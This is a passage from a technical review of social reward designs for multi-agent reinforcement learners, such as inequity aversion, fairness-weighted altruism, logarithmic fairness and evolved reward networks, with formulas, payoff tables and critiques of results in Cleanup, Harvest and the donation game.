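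Suppose a high earner and a low earner each pick ten apples. They have behaved identically, but one earns 15 and the other 5, so inequity aversion penalises both for the difference. In the experiment, low earners trained with inequity aversion stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. With social value orientation, a reward intended to encourage cooperation, low earners aimed their beams specifically at high earners, because removing a high earner narrowed the gap.

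Demir and colleagues therefore compare each agent with its own record. Before calculating the social term, they convert an agent's smoothed reward e to

(e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min),

where e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest values it has reached so far. They also let the designer put more weight on the social term for agents whose actions affect others more, and they replace full knowledge of everyone's rewards with local estimates. With these changes, both types of agent in Harvest cooperated more, and low earners no longer singled out high earners.

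The modified inequity aversion brought a similar improvement in Coins, a game for two agents. Each agent has its own colour and earns a reward for any coin it picks up, but taking a coin of the other's colour reduces the other agent's reward by more than the taker gains. One agent again received higher rewards than the other. Selfish agents took every coin they could and averaged a return of about zero. With the modified inequity aversion, both agents learned to take only coins of their own colour, and both earned more.

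However, the formula compares an agent with what it has earned rather than what it could have earned. If others have kept an agent's rewards low throughout an episode, its highest value is also low, so the agent can appear to be doing well. The conversion corrects for differences in the size of rewards better than for differences in access to them.

### Combining altruism with fairness

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines concern for others' rewards with concern for equality in one formula. With α as the social weight, the subjective return for two agents is

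((1 − α) · own^ρ + α · other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is 1, this is the ordinary weighted average. As ρ falls, unequal outcomes count for less, and when ρ is very low, the value approaches the smaller of the two returns. The formula uses each agent's discounted future return instead of single rewards, so taking turns can count as equal.

Take α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, the values that they chose for Cleanup after a search:

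| Own return, other's return | Weighted average (ρ = 1) | With fairness (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 10 | 7 | 1.7 |
| 10, 0 | 3 | 0.02 |

With the weighted average, an agent with this social weight would rather give everything away than share equally. The fairness parameter reverses that preference, but the agent still counts its partner's outcome.

The researchers trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where half of all cleaning attempts fail. They report only group measures, but with two agents we can use the group return and the equality score to estimate what each agent earned. The per-episode figures below are approximate because they combine averages over each method's ten runs.

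| Reward for both agents | Group return | Better-off agent | Worse-off agent | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism plus fairness | 310 | 191 | 119 | 9 |
| Average of both rewards | 180 | 175 | 5 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 98 | 42 | 2 |
| Own reward only | 120 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

Even the worse-off agent in a pair with the combined reward earned more than the better-off agent in a selfish pair. This is good evidence that both agents benefit when both have the preference. The pairs trained on the average of both rewards spent almost as much time cleaning, but one agent did all of it and earned almost nothing. Sharing the cleaning also seems more efficient, since the pairs with the combined reward earned about 60% more per unit of cleaning.

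Raising the social weight made agents clean more, but extreme values made rewards and work very unequal among them. Lowering ρ made both more equal, with little effect on total cleaning.

In Harvest, pairs with the combined reward earned 720 per episode, compared with 490 for selfish pairs, and equality was high with every method. This comparison appears to rest on a single random seed, so it is much weaker evidence than the one in Cleanup. With five agents in Harvest, changing ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference, and even ρ = −10 did not fully prevent the group's performance from declining during training. The paper appeared in July 2026, but its manuscript has a 2022 conference header and its baselines date from 2018 or earlier.

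### Proportional fairness

Xu and colleagues use logarithms to make an agent care more about a partner that has little. Their subjective reward for two agents is

log(own) + θ · log(other),

where θ is the additive weight used earlier. An extra apple adds more to the logarithm of a small reward than to that of a large one. At θ = 1, maximising this sum is the same as maximising the product of the two rewards. In the game with a third action from the previous section, mutual cooperation pays 10 each and self-sacrifice pays 21 and 0. Sacrifice gives the larger sum, but its product is 0, compared with 100 for cooperation.

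To find when mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, T for defecting on a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. An agent facing a cooperator gets (1 + θ) · log R by cooperating and log T + θ · log S by defecting. Cooperation is at least as good when

θ ≥ (log T − log R) / (log R − log S).

In a stag hunt, T is no greater than R, so the condition holds even at θ = 0.

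Logarithms require positive payoffs, so the formula does not apply directly to the donation game. If we add 2 to every payoff, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 2, defecting alone 4 and cooperating alone 1. The condition is then θ ≥ 0.26, compared with 0.5 for an agent that adds the payoffs without logarithms. At θ = 0.5, the subjective rewards (using natural logarithms) are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
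|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1.65 | 0.69 |
| **Agent defects** | 1.39 | 1.04 |

The agent now prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector. No ordinary social weight produces this pattern in the donation game. With logarithms, the agent would cooperate with a defector only if θ were above 1. When two such agents play each other, their subjective rewards form a stag hunt, so they can still get stuck in mutual defection. A selfish partner cannot exploit such an agent in the long run, because the agent would learn to defect and earn the same objective reward as a selfish learner.

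This protection depends on where we set zero. If we add 3 to the payoffs of the donation game instead of 2, the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator rises from 0.26 to 0.32, and the threshold for cooperating with a defector falls from 1 to 0.79. As the constant grows, both thresholds approach 0.5 and the protection disappears, although the game is otherwise the same. A designer who uses this reward therefore has to choose what counts as a payoff of zero.

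Xu and colleagues apply the logarithm to each agent's expected return in games with many steps. This divides each agent's gains in the policy gradient by its expected return. If the expected return is 10 apples for agent 1 and 2 apples for agent 2, then agent 1 with θ = 1 gives an extra apple for agent 2 five times the weight of an extra apple for itself.

In Cleanup with seven agents and short episodes of 100 steps, agents that all had θ = 1 collected about 120 apples in total, divided fairly evenly. Agents trained on the plain sum of rewards collected about 40, and only two of the seven learned to harvest. Those two averaged up to 20 apples each, while an equal share of 120 is about 17. The fairer reward therefore helped five agents a great deal but may have left the other two slightly worse off, which the group return does not show.

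With the PPO version of the algorithm, groups with θ = 0.7 collected the most apples. Groups with θ = 1, or full concern for the others, collected the fewest and shared them least evenly. Setting θ to 0.2 also gave poor results, apparently because the agents had too little reason to clean. The researchers have no proof that their algorithms converge. They also say that seven agents put too little pressure on the supply of apples in their version of Cleanup, so the method still needs a test under scarcity.

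### What a single agent gains

These experiments mostly give a social reward to every agent in the group, and they differ in how much they report about individuals:

| Study | What it reports about individuals | A lone prosocial agent among selfish ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Choices in the two-room games, but only group results for inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest | One envious agent among five in Harvest |
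| McKee and colleagues | Median return, and each agent's reward relative to the others | No |
| Demir and colleagues | Average return for each type of agent | No |
| *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* | Nothing directly, though its two-agent results allow an estimate | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Apples collected by each agent when θ = 1 | No |

To measure whether being prosocial benefits the individual agent, a researcher would train a group of selfish agents, replace one with a prosocial agent, train the group again, and compare what the agent in that position earns. The experiment with one envious agent in Harvest is the closest to this test. It shows that the group collects more apples, but not whether the envious agent, which gives up reward to fine others, earns more than a selfish agent would in its place. It might, even if it earns less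 than the rest of its group, because a selfish group soon runs out of apples. Envy also differs from concern for others' welfare, so a good result for the envious agent would not show that a prosocial agent benefits.

In Cleanup, a lone prosocial agent may lose little by cleaning. The least prosocial populations that McKee and colleagues trained earned about zero in total, so an agent that cleaned for part of the episode and picked apples for the rest could easily do better. But it might learn to do this without a social reward. In all ten selfish pairs in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, only one agent cleaned. We estimate that the worse-off agent in such a pair earned about 20 apples, more than it would have earned if nobody had cleaned.

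A social reward would have to bring the agent more than that, for example by leading its partner to share the cleaning. Hughes and colleagues' comparisons of cooperators and defectors suggest that this will be difficult, since an agent surrounded by cooperators in Cleanup earns more by staying in the orchard. A partner that is rewarded only for its own apples has no obvious reason to start cleaning because someone else does. Fines could give it a reason, but *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports that agents with its combined reward tend not to punish free riders.

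## Which subjective rewards survive selection by objective reward?

When the agents that earn the most objective reward are copied or leave the most offspring, a subjective reward spreads only if agents that learn from it earn more objective reward than the rest of the population. Whether concern for others can spread this way depends mainly on whether other agents respond to it and on who meets whom.

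### Visible and hidden preferences

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach, in which preferences guide behaviour and objective payoffs determine which preferences spread. A preference can invade a population if a rare agent that has it earns more than the rest of the population. A preference is evolutionarily stable if no other preference can invade once everyone has it.

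The main finding is that other-regarding preferences may be stable if players can see each other's preferences before they act. Otherwise, selection leads back to preferences that match the objective payoffs. Dridi and Akçay (2018) summarise this result in *Learning to Cooperate* and credit it to Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and to Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007).

In Bester and Güth's effort game, when every agent has θ = 1/3, each chooses an effort of 0.75 and earns 0.469. If partners can see that a newcomer is selfish, they work less hard with it and it earns only 0.465, so its preference doesn't spread. If they can't see this, they keep their effort at 0.75, and the newcomer's preference spreads because it earns 0.473 by choosing an effort of 0.6875.

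Repeated interactions reveal preferences through behaviour, as Dridi and Akçay point out, so agents don't have to inspect each other's reward functions. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, cites proofs that players who update their beliefs rationally over repeated encounters can, under certain conditions, learn each other's preferences accurately.

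Prosocial preferences do not always survive selection, even when they are visible. In a single round of the donation game, an agent with a fixed social weight above 1/3 cooperates with everyone, including partners it knows to be selfish. A selfish agent therefore gains nothing by hiding its preference, and it earns more than the agents it exploits.

Visibility can also destabilise preferences that lead to poor outcomes. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allowed every possible utility function and showed that a stable population must then be efficient. In the effort game, two agents with θ = 1/3 earn 0.469 each, but they would earn 0.5 each if both chose an effort of 1. A mutant could use a strategy economists call the secret handshake, treating residents exactly as they treat each other but choosing an effort of 1 when it meets another mutant. It would earn 0.469 with residents, as they do with each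 other, and 0.5 with other mutants.

### Assortment, partner choice and deception

A hidden preference can survive if agents that share it meet more often than by chance (assortative matching). In the donation game, suppose each agent meets its own kind in a share r of its encounters and a random partner in the rest. A cooperator loses 1 in every encounter, but the share of encounters in which it receives 2 is higher than a defector's by r. Its average payoff therefore exceeds a defector's by 2r − 1, so cooperation spreads when r is above 1/2. For a general cost c and benefit b, the threshold is c/b.

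*Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions* (Alger and Lehmann, 2023) models a preference suited to populations where agents tend to meet others of their own type. A semi-Kantian agent puts weight 1 − κ on its own payoff and weight κ on the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does. In the donation game, switching to cooperation lowers the first payoff by 1 and raises the second by 1. The agent therefore cooperates when κ is above 1/2, which is also the level of assortment above which cooperation yields the higher payoff. This preference ignores the partner's payoff, so it produces cooperation without being other-regarding.

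Partner choice can create assortment without labels. A cooperator that leaves a defector after one round loses 1 only once, while two cooperators that find each other can stay together and earn 1 per round. As cooperators pair off, the agents still looking for partners are increasingly defectors. This protection is weaker if agents can't refuse a partner, as in Tennant and colleagues' partner-choice experiments.

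When preferences are visible, an agent can gain by faking them. In the effort game, a selfish agent that passes for one with θ = 1/3 earns 0.473, while an agent that really has this preference earns 0.469. Faking the preference is therefore better than having it only if the deception reduces the agent's reward by less than 0.004. The Center on Long-Term Risk's researchers acknowledge that players often have an incentive to deceive. They cite a model by Heller and Mohlin in which preferences and the ability to fake them evolve together. The stable outcomes in that model depend on how much this ability reduces an agent's payoff.

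### Reinforcement learners with inherited rewards

In Dridi and Akçay's model, agents learn by trial and error instead of going straight to an equilibrium. Agents from a large population pair up at random, and each pair plays a repeated donation game with benefit b and cost c. Every agent inherits four subjective rewards, one for each outcome of a round, and learns from these instead of from its objective payoffs. Its fitness is its own average objective payoff once learning has settled.

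The agent keeps a value V for each action. After a round, it updates only the value of the action it took:

V(action taken) ← V(action taken) + η_t · (inherited reward for the outcome).

The step size η_t shrinks over time, so the first rounds matter most. The agent cooperates with probability

exp(λV(C)) / [exp(λV(C)) + exp(λV(D))],

where λ determines how strongly it favours the action with the higher value.

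Under this rule, the sign of a reward matters more than its size. Suppose two agents have begun to defect, and each gets a reward of 0.1 for mutual defection. The value of defecting rises every round while the value of cooperating stays the same, so they become more and more likely to defect, even if the reward for mutual cooperation is 5. Dridi and Akçay show that a pair can settle firmly on an outcome if it gives both agents a positive reward, but not if it gives either a negative one. Adding the same constant to all four of an agent's rewards doesn't change its preferences between outcomes, but under this rule it can change what the agent learns. The results may therefore not apply to algorithms that compare average returns.

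### The four types

Dridi and Akçay first compare four types, which they define by the signs of the rewards:

| Type | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | + | − | + | 0 |
| Other-regard | + | + | − | − |
| Selfish | − | − | + | + |
| Manipulator | + | − | + | − |

An agent that learns from its own payoff is usually called selfish, but here it is called Realistic. The type called Selfish gets a negative subjective reward even for mutual cooperation, where its payoff is b − c.

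With b = 2 and c = 1, a learner with a social weight α below 1/3 is also Realistic. Between 1/3 and 2/3, it gets a positive reward for every outcome except mutual defection, which gives 0. Above 2/3, it gets a negative reward for exploiting its partner, which makes it similar to Other-regard. Results about Other-regard therefore apply to agents that count their partner's reward more than twice as much as their own, not to agents that count both equally.

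*Learning to cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2016), a preprint of the same study, lists the outcomes each pair of agents can settle on. Two Selfish agents always defect and two Other-regard agents always cooperate, but two Realistic agents can end up doing either, depending on luck in the early rounds. No general formula gives the probability that they end up cooperating, so Dridi and Akçay leave it as an unknown, q.

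A Manipulator that faces a constant defector never settles on one action, because it gets a negative reward whatever it does. The share of the time it cooperates equals its penalty for mutual defection divided by the sum of that penalty and its penalty for being exploited. If being exploited is twice as bad for it as mutual defection, it cooperates a third of the time.

With b = 2 and c = 1, the row type earns the following objective payoffs when paired with the column type:

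| | Realistic | Other-regard | Manipulator | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Realistic** | q₁ | 2 − q₂ | q₃ + 2(1 − q₃)w | 0 |
| **Other-regard** | 2q₂ − 1 | 1 | 2q₄ − 1 | −1 |
| **Manipulator** | q₃ − (1 − q₃)w | 2 − q₄ | 1 | −w |
| **Selfish** | 0 | 2 | 2w | 0 |

Here q₁ is the chance that two Realistic agents end up cooperating. That chance is q₂ for a Realistic agent paired with an Other-regard agent, q₃ for Realistic with Manipulator, and q₄ for Other-regard with Manipulator.

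Every other type can invade a population of Other-regard agents. Other-regard agents earn 1 with each other, while a Selfish newcomer earns 2, and Realistic and Manipulator newcomers earn more than 1 unless they always end up cooperating. A Selfish population isn't stable either. A Realistic newcomer earns 0 against Selfish agents, the same as they earn against each other, but it earns q₁ when it meets another Realistic agent.

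A population of Manipulators earns 1 per agent. It can resist invasion if w is below 1/2, which means being exploited is worse for Manipulators than mutual defection. A Realistic population can also be stable, mainly when the benefit of cooperation is low compared with its cost.

Other-regard can survive only in a mixed population that includes Realistic agents. It can invade a Realistic population if 2q₂ − 1 > q₁, where q₁ is how often two Realistic agents cooperate and q₂ is how often a Realistic agent cooperates with an Other-regard partner. If q₁ is 50%, q₂ has to be more than 75%. With b = 5, q₂ only has to be more than 60%.

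Dridi and Akçay's formulas also allow stable mixtures. With b = 5, q₁ = 0.4, q₂ = 0.8 and no Manipulators, the population settles at 25% Realistic, 50% Other-regard and 25% Selfish. Every type then earns 2.5 on average, although agents in an all-Other-regard population would earn 4 each. Nobody has derived the values of q, so the analysis shows that such mixtures are possible but not how likely they are.

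### When all four rewards can evolve

In simulations, Dridi and Akçay let each of the four rewards take any value from −10 to 10. Pairs played 150 rounds. The population of 2,000 agents shared one set of rewards at a time, and the program repeatedly proposed a mutant set and calculated whether it would take over. Because each of the four rewards can be positive or negative, there are 16 possible combinations of signs. If the population spent equal time in each, every combination would account for 6.25% of the time. Six combinations consistently accounted for more than 10%:

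| Combination | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid Sucker's Payoff | + | − | + | + |
| Manipulator | + | − | + | − |
| Matcher | + | − | − | + |
| Pareto | + | − | − | − |
| Selfish | − | − | + | + |
| Anti-Cooperation | − | + | + | + |

The first four have a positive reward for mutual cooperation and a negative one for being exploited. Agents with these rewards can learn to cooperate with willing partners, and Dridi and Akçay compare their behaviour to tit-for-tat. Avoid Sucker's Payoff, which behaves like Realistic, was the most common when the benefit of cooperation was low. As the benefit rose, the other three became better able to invade it, and cooperation became more frequent.

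Selfish rewards persisted about 15–20% of the time at every benefit-to-cost ratio, and at high ratios they were the most common. Of the other five combinations, only Avoid Sucker's Payoff and Matcher could invade them. Both give a positive reward for mutual defection, so agents with these rewards can settle on defecting against a Selfish partner, whereas Manipulator and Pareto agents get a negative reward for either action and never fully stop cooperating.

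The length of the game also matters. Results were essentially the same with 50 rounds, but with only 10, Selfish rewards were the most common at every ratio. Conditional cooperators didn't have time to learn to defect against Selfish partners, which quickly learned a single behaviour. McAvoy and colleagues' fairness-mediated learners similarly lost to selfish ones when selection came too early.

The evolved rewards ranked the outcomes differently from the objective payoffs. Mutual defection had the highest reward on average, although it ranks third by objective payoff. To avoid being exploited by a defector, an agent that plays repeatedly but learns from one round at a time needs a positive reward for mutual defection, even though that outcome's objective payoff is zero.

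### When rewards depend on the partner's payoff

An inherited reward for mutual cooperation is not necessarily concern for the partner, because mutual cooperation pays the agent too. In a second set of simulations, Dridi and Akçay therefore tied the reward to both payoffs:

own + θ · other + μ · (own + c + k)(other + c + k) + ν · |own − other|.

The coefficients θ, μ and ν evolve between −1 and 1, while k is fixed at 2. The coefficient θ is the additive weight used earlier. A positive μ represents multiplicative concern, which makes the partner's payoff count for more when the agent is doing well. The term for the gap between the payoffs is added to the reward, so a negative ν lowers the reward for unequal outcomes, which represents inequity aversion.

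When the benefit of cooperation was low, θ and ν were negative on average and μ was close to 0, so the agents were both competitive and averse to inequality. Above a certain benefit-to-cost ratio, concern for the partner evolved in its multiplicative form, with μ jumping to about 0.5, while θ and ν moved closer to 0 but stayed negative.

In the simulations, mutual defection became rarer and outcomes in which only one agent cooperated became more common, but mutual cooperation did not. With b = 10, c = 1 and μ = 0.5, and with θ and ν left out, the rewards are 81 for mutual cooperation, 12 for cooperating alone, 23 for defecting alone and 4.5 for mutual defection. Mutual cooperation gives the highest reward, but a pair can settle on any of the four outcomes because all the rewards are positive. Replacing mutual defection with cooperation by one agent raises the group return, since each act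 of cooperation adds b − c to it, but the agent that cooperates alone loses c every round.

The form of the reward may have contributed to this result. The added constants make the multiplicative term positive for every outcome, so a higher μ raises all four rewards as well as increasing concern for the partner. Under this learning rule, raising all four rewards can change behaviour by itself.

### Rational agents with visible social weights

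Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, let the social weight α evolve. Their agents don't learn. They meet in pairs for a single round, know each other's weights, and play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by their subjective rewards. They then reproduce according to their objective payoffs. All 10,000 agents start with α = 0, and one offspring in a thousand gets a new weight at random.

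R, S, T and P again stand for the payoffs from mutual cooperation, cooperating alone, defecting alone and mutual defection. An agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if its weight α is above (T − R)/(T − S), and with a defector if α is above (P − S)/(T − S). If the first threshold is lower than the second, agents with weights between the two are conditional cooperators. In a prisoner's dilemma, the first threshold is lower only if R + P is greater than T + S.

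Salahshour and Couzin's prisoner's dilemma has T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, so conditional cooperators can exist only if R is above 4. Cooperation evolved in that range and not below it. With R = 4.5, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2. The row agent then earns the following objective payoffs:

| | Partner has α = 0.5 | Partner has α = 0.15 | Partner has α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **α = 0.5 (always cooperates)** | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
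| **α = 0.15 (conditional cooperator)** | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1 |
| **α = 0 (always defects)** | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Two conditional cooperators earn only 2.6 each because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria for them. The model has them randomise in such cases, and here each cooperates half the time.

These payoffs lead to a cycle. Conditional cooperators can invade a population of defectors because the two earn the same when they meet, while conditional cooperators earn more with each other. Unconditional cooperators then spread because they avoid the coordination failures that conditional cooperators have with each other. Once unconditional cooperators are common, defectors exploit them and spread again. The simulations showed this cycle, so no single weight was stable. Placing agents on a grid, where they met only their neighbours, weakened the cycle but hardly changed the average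 level of cooperation.

In the stag hunt, the population evolved into agents that always hunt. The weight this requires, (P − S)/(T − S), is the same threshold that Peysakhovich and Lerer derived for learners. In the snowdrift game, weights evolved to just above the point at which an agent cooperates with a cooperator.

In Salahshour and Couzin's results for the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation did not evolve when R was below 4. This contradicts their statement that such agents solve all the known strategic problems of two-person, two-strategy games. Defectors also win in the donation game, where no social weight makes an agent cooperate only with cooperators. The model depends on agents knowing each other's weights exactly, and Salahshour and Couzin leave uncertainty about the weights to future work.

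Different social weights can also coexist through evolutionary branching, in which a population that began with a single weight splits into groups with different ones. In *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, Cheikbossian and Peña find that this can happen when agents contribute to a shared good and learn from those who earn more.

### Fixed actions and the cost of complexity

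Models with visible preferences usually assume that an agent always chooses its best response to its partner's preference. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* objects that this assumption excludes agents that commit to an action. When models include such agents, an other-regarding preference is no longer the only stable strategy.

In the effort game with all residents at θ = 1/3, a newcomer that always chooses an effort of 0.75 earns 0.469 both with the residents and with its own kind. The residents earn exactly the same, so selection does not remove the newcomer. A partner responds to its commitment to high effort just as it would to real concern.

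If working out a best response also carries a penalty, however small, the fixed-action agent earns slightly more than the caring one and replaces it. Once nobody responds to anyone else's preference, an effort of 0.75 is no longer worthwhile. An agent that always chooses 0.6875 earns 0.473 against partners fixed at 0.75. Efforts then fall to the selfish equilibrium of 2/3. The researchers prove more generally that, in a single game with such penalties, the only evolutionarily stable strategy is to play the Nash equilibrium of the objective game.

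The researchers argue that agents rarely face only one game. An agent with fixed actions needs a separate action for each game, while an agent with an other-regarding preference can use the same θ in all of them. In numerical experiments, the population converged to maximising an other-regarding reward when the penalty on the number of game-specific parameters was large enough.

The effort game favours concern when effort helps the partner and spite when it hurts them, so a single θ has to be a compromise. In the experiments, the mix of games determined how altruistic or spiteful the agents became. The paper also argues that complexity costs block the secret handshake, because a mutant needs a more complicated strategy to treat its own kind differently.

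This gives a plausible reason for preferences to evolve instead of fixed actions, but it depends on the size of the penalties. If the penalty for fixed actions is small enough, the usual result does not return.

### Evolving rewards for deep learners

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) tested selection on social rewards in Cleanup and Harvest. They trained 50 agents and drew five for each episode. Each agent learned from its own reward plus the output of a small neural network, the reward network, whose inputs were the recent rewards of all five agents. Reinforcement learning changed the agents' policies quickly, while mutation and selection changed the reward networks' weights slowly.

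The researchers varied who met whom and what selection acted on. All the results are group returns:

| Reward network | Matching | Selection of reward networks | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | By cooperativeness | None | Same as above | Same as above |
| One per agent | Random | Agent's own return | No better than without one | Moderately better |
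| One per agent | By cooperativeness | Agent's own return | Very high | Very high |
| One shared by all five | Random | Group return | Very high | Very high |

Selection on an agent's own return failed to produce effective social rewards when partners were assigned at random. This agrees with the theory for hidden preferences. The agents could not see each other's reward networks, and partners changed between episodes, so others had little chance to respond to a particular agent's concern for them.

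Grouping agents by cooperativeness solved the problem, but only when the agents also had reward networks. In Cleanup, Wang and colleagues measured cooperativeness by how often an agent had cleaned in the previous episode. In Harvest, they measured it by how far an agent's return fell below the group's average, so an agent that was merely bad at finding apples would also have counted as cooperative. They note that in most environments, agents do not have access to an honest signal of this kind.

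In each episode, the program gave all five agents the same reward network but different policies. It selected policies by each agent's own return and reward networks by the whole group's return. This method needed no signal of how cooperative each agent was. Its results matched those from grouping agents by cooperativeness and those from the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand.

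This arrangement amounts to perfect assortment, because different reward networks never compete within a group. The group return is then five times what the average agent with that network earns. The experiment shows that group-level selection can find useful social rewards, but not that an agent with such a reward would earn more than a selfish agent in the same group.

The evolved networks differed between the games. Wang and colleagues interpret the Cleanup network as a simple one that makes other agents' rewards rewarding in themselves. The Harvest network had two large weights of opposite sign, which they think may have helped keep others from taking too many apples. Rewards were divided very equally in Harvest but less so in Cleanup, even when the group did well.

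In another version, the reward networks used each agent's estimate of its future rewards instead of the rewards it had recently received. Groups generally did worse and learning was less stable, probably because the estimates are poor early in training. Both versions assumed that every agent knew the others' rewards or estimates exactly, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is not typical of real-world systems.

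## How can an agent count a reward it cannot observe?

Nearly all the social rewards described so far need the other agents' objective rewards as input. In a simulation, the training program has these rewards and can pass them to the agent. Outside a simulation, an agent rarely sees them. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of autonomous vehicles from different manufacturers, which have no reason to report their objectives to one another. An agent that does obtain another's reward still has to weigh it against its own, which makes sense only if both are on the same scale.

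### Rewards on different scales

Suppose agent 1 plays the donation game with a social weight of 0.1. Cooperating lowers its own reward by 1 and raises agent 2's by 2, so agent 1's subjective reward changes by 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7, and it defects. Now suppose agent 2's designer records the same payoffs in units a tenth of the size, which makes all of agent 2's rewards ten times as large. Cooperating now changes agent 1's subjective reward by −0.9 + 0.1 × 20 = 1.1, so it cooperates, although only the units have changed.

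Multiplying the partner's rewards by k turns a social weight of α into an effective weight of

αk / (1 − α + αk).

With k = 10, a weight of 0.1 has the same effect as a weight of 0.53. With k = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 has the same effect as a weight of 0.09, which is far below the cooperation threshold of 1/3.

Agent 2's choices don't reveal the scale of its rewards. If it is selfish, its best policies are the same whether it gets 2 or 20. Adding a constant to all of agent 2's rewards doesn't matter when they enter a weighted average in a game of fixed length, but it distorts any reward that compares levels. For example, an inequity-averse agent would always see itself as behind a partner whose rewards are all 3 points higher.

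### Averaging over possible rewards

An agent that doesn't know another agent's reward can list the possibilities and give each a probability. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) defines a subjective reward as the agent's own reward plus each other agent's expected reward multiplied by a "caring coefficient". If agent 1 thinks its help in the donation game is equally likely to be worth 2 or nothing to agent 2, the expected benefit is 1. The social weight agent 1 needs to cooperate then rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

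In their main setting, the agent finishes its task before the others begin theirs, and it counts the future reward that others can expect from the state it leaves behind. Suppose two equally likely estimates of that reward both start at 5, and an action would change them to 9 and 3. The average rises to 6, so an agent that counts the average favours the action. An agent that counts the worst case sees a fall from 5 to 3. A third agent counts only harm, so it treats the 9 as a 5 and sees the average fall to 4.

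An agent with such a reward may avoid finishing, because it is penalized for the harm it causes only at the end. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will finish if every step gives it a negative reward, future rewards are not discounted, and some policy is certain to reach the end. The designer still has to supply the probabilities, and the possible rewards must already be on the same scale as the agent's own.

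### Judging others by one's own reward

In Mohamed and colleagues' method, each agent estimates the others' rewards from its experience of its own. During training, each agent sees what the others observe and do, but it sees only its own rewards. It trains a model to predict its reward from what it observed before an action, the action itself, and what it observed afterwards. It then applies this model to the other agents' experiences. An agent that has learned that eating an apple gives a reward of 1 will predict the same reward when another agent eats an apple.

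The observer's predictions of other agents' rewards replace the true rewards in an ordinary social preference, which the researchers then call self-referenced. These predictions put everyone's outcomes on the observer's own scale, so they can match the true rewards only if the same events reward every agent in the same way.

The researchers tried two places for the social term:

- **In the reward.** The agent adds the social term to its own reward and learns from the sum, as in the earlier methods.
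- **In the advantage.** Many policy gradient algorithms weight each action by its advantage, an estimate of how much better things went after the action than the agent expected. Here, the agent also calculates how much better things went for each of the others than it would have expected in their position. A benevolent agent adds α times the average of these scores to its own advantage.

With the second method, the agent keeps its own objective reward, and only its policy updates are social. The researchers note that these updates do not maximise any fixed social objective, so the agent has no other-regarding subjective reward in the usual sense. The agent also rescales all scores to the same spread before adding them. This stops large rewards from dominating, but it also makes a partner with little at stake count as much as one with a lot at stake.

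For the reward method, the researchers also tested a look-ahead, which adds the reward the observer would expect to receive if it were in the other agent's position. Without it, the observer estimates a low reward for an agent that has just cleaned a river, even though apples are about to grow for that agent.

They compared these agents with selfish ones and with agents that saw the true rewards. In Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pay 1 each to pull a lever before anyone at the door can collect 10, so the highest possible total is 17. The other games were Clean Up with five agents and Commons Harvest with seven. Each cell gives the group's total return, followed by the return of its worst-off agent, averaged over eight runs:

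| Agents | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3; −0.3 | 248; 5 | 211; 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17; −1 | 1,530; 0 | 657; 0.6 |
| Benevolent, self-referenced, in the advantage | 15.7; −1 | 1,286; 83 | 416; 8.5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17; −1 | 964; 96 | −1,935; −771 |
| Inequity-averse, self-referenced, in the reward with look-ahead | 17; −1 | 1,353; 252 | 271; 0.3 |

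In Escape Room and Clean Up, agents that could not see others' rewards cooperated about as well as agents that could. In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents produced considerably more when they saw the true rewards. The researchers attribute this partly to a poor reward model, which was dominated by the large penalties for being hit by a beam.

The inequity-averse agents in Clean Up did better with predicted rewards than with true ones, but the comparison is not quite fair because only the agents with predicted rewards had the look-ahead. The look-ahead doubled their total, so without it they would have produced less than the agents that saw the true rewards.

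In Commons Harvest, the worst-off agent in a group earned less with every kind of social agent in the table than with selfish agents. The researchers also trained control agents that rescaled their own rewards and ignored everyone else. Groups of these agents earned 302 in total, and their worst-off agents earned 31. Some of the improvement over selfish agents in this game may therefore not come from concern for others.

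In Escape Room, the same three agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. To spread the penalty, the researchers had each agent track everyone's estimated returns across episodes and discount its own gains when it was ahead. With inequity-averse agents, the worst-off agent's return rose from −1 to 1.3, but the total return fell from the optimum of 17 to about 13. The agents now shared the task, but they had no way to agree on who should pull the lever each time.

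### When the observer's view is wrong

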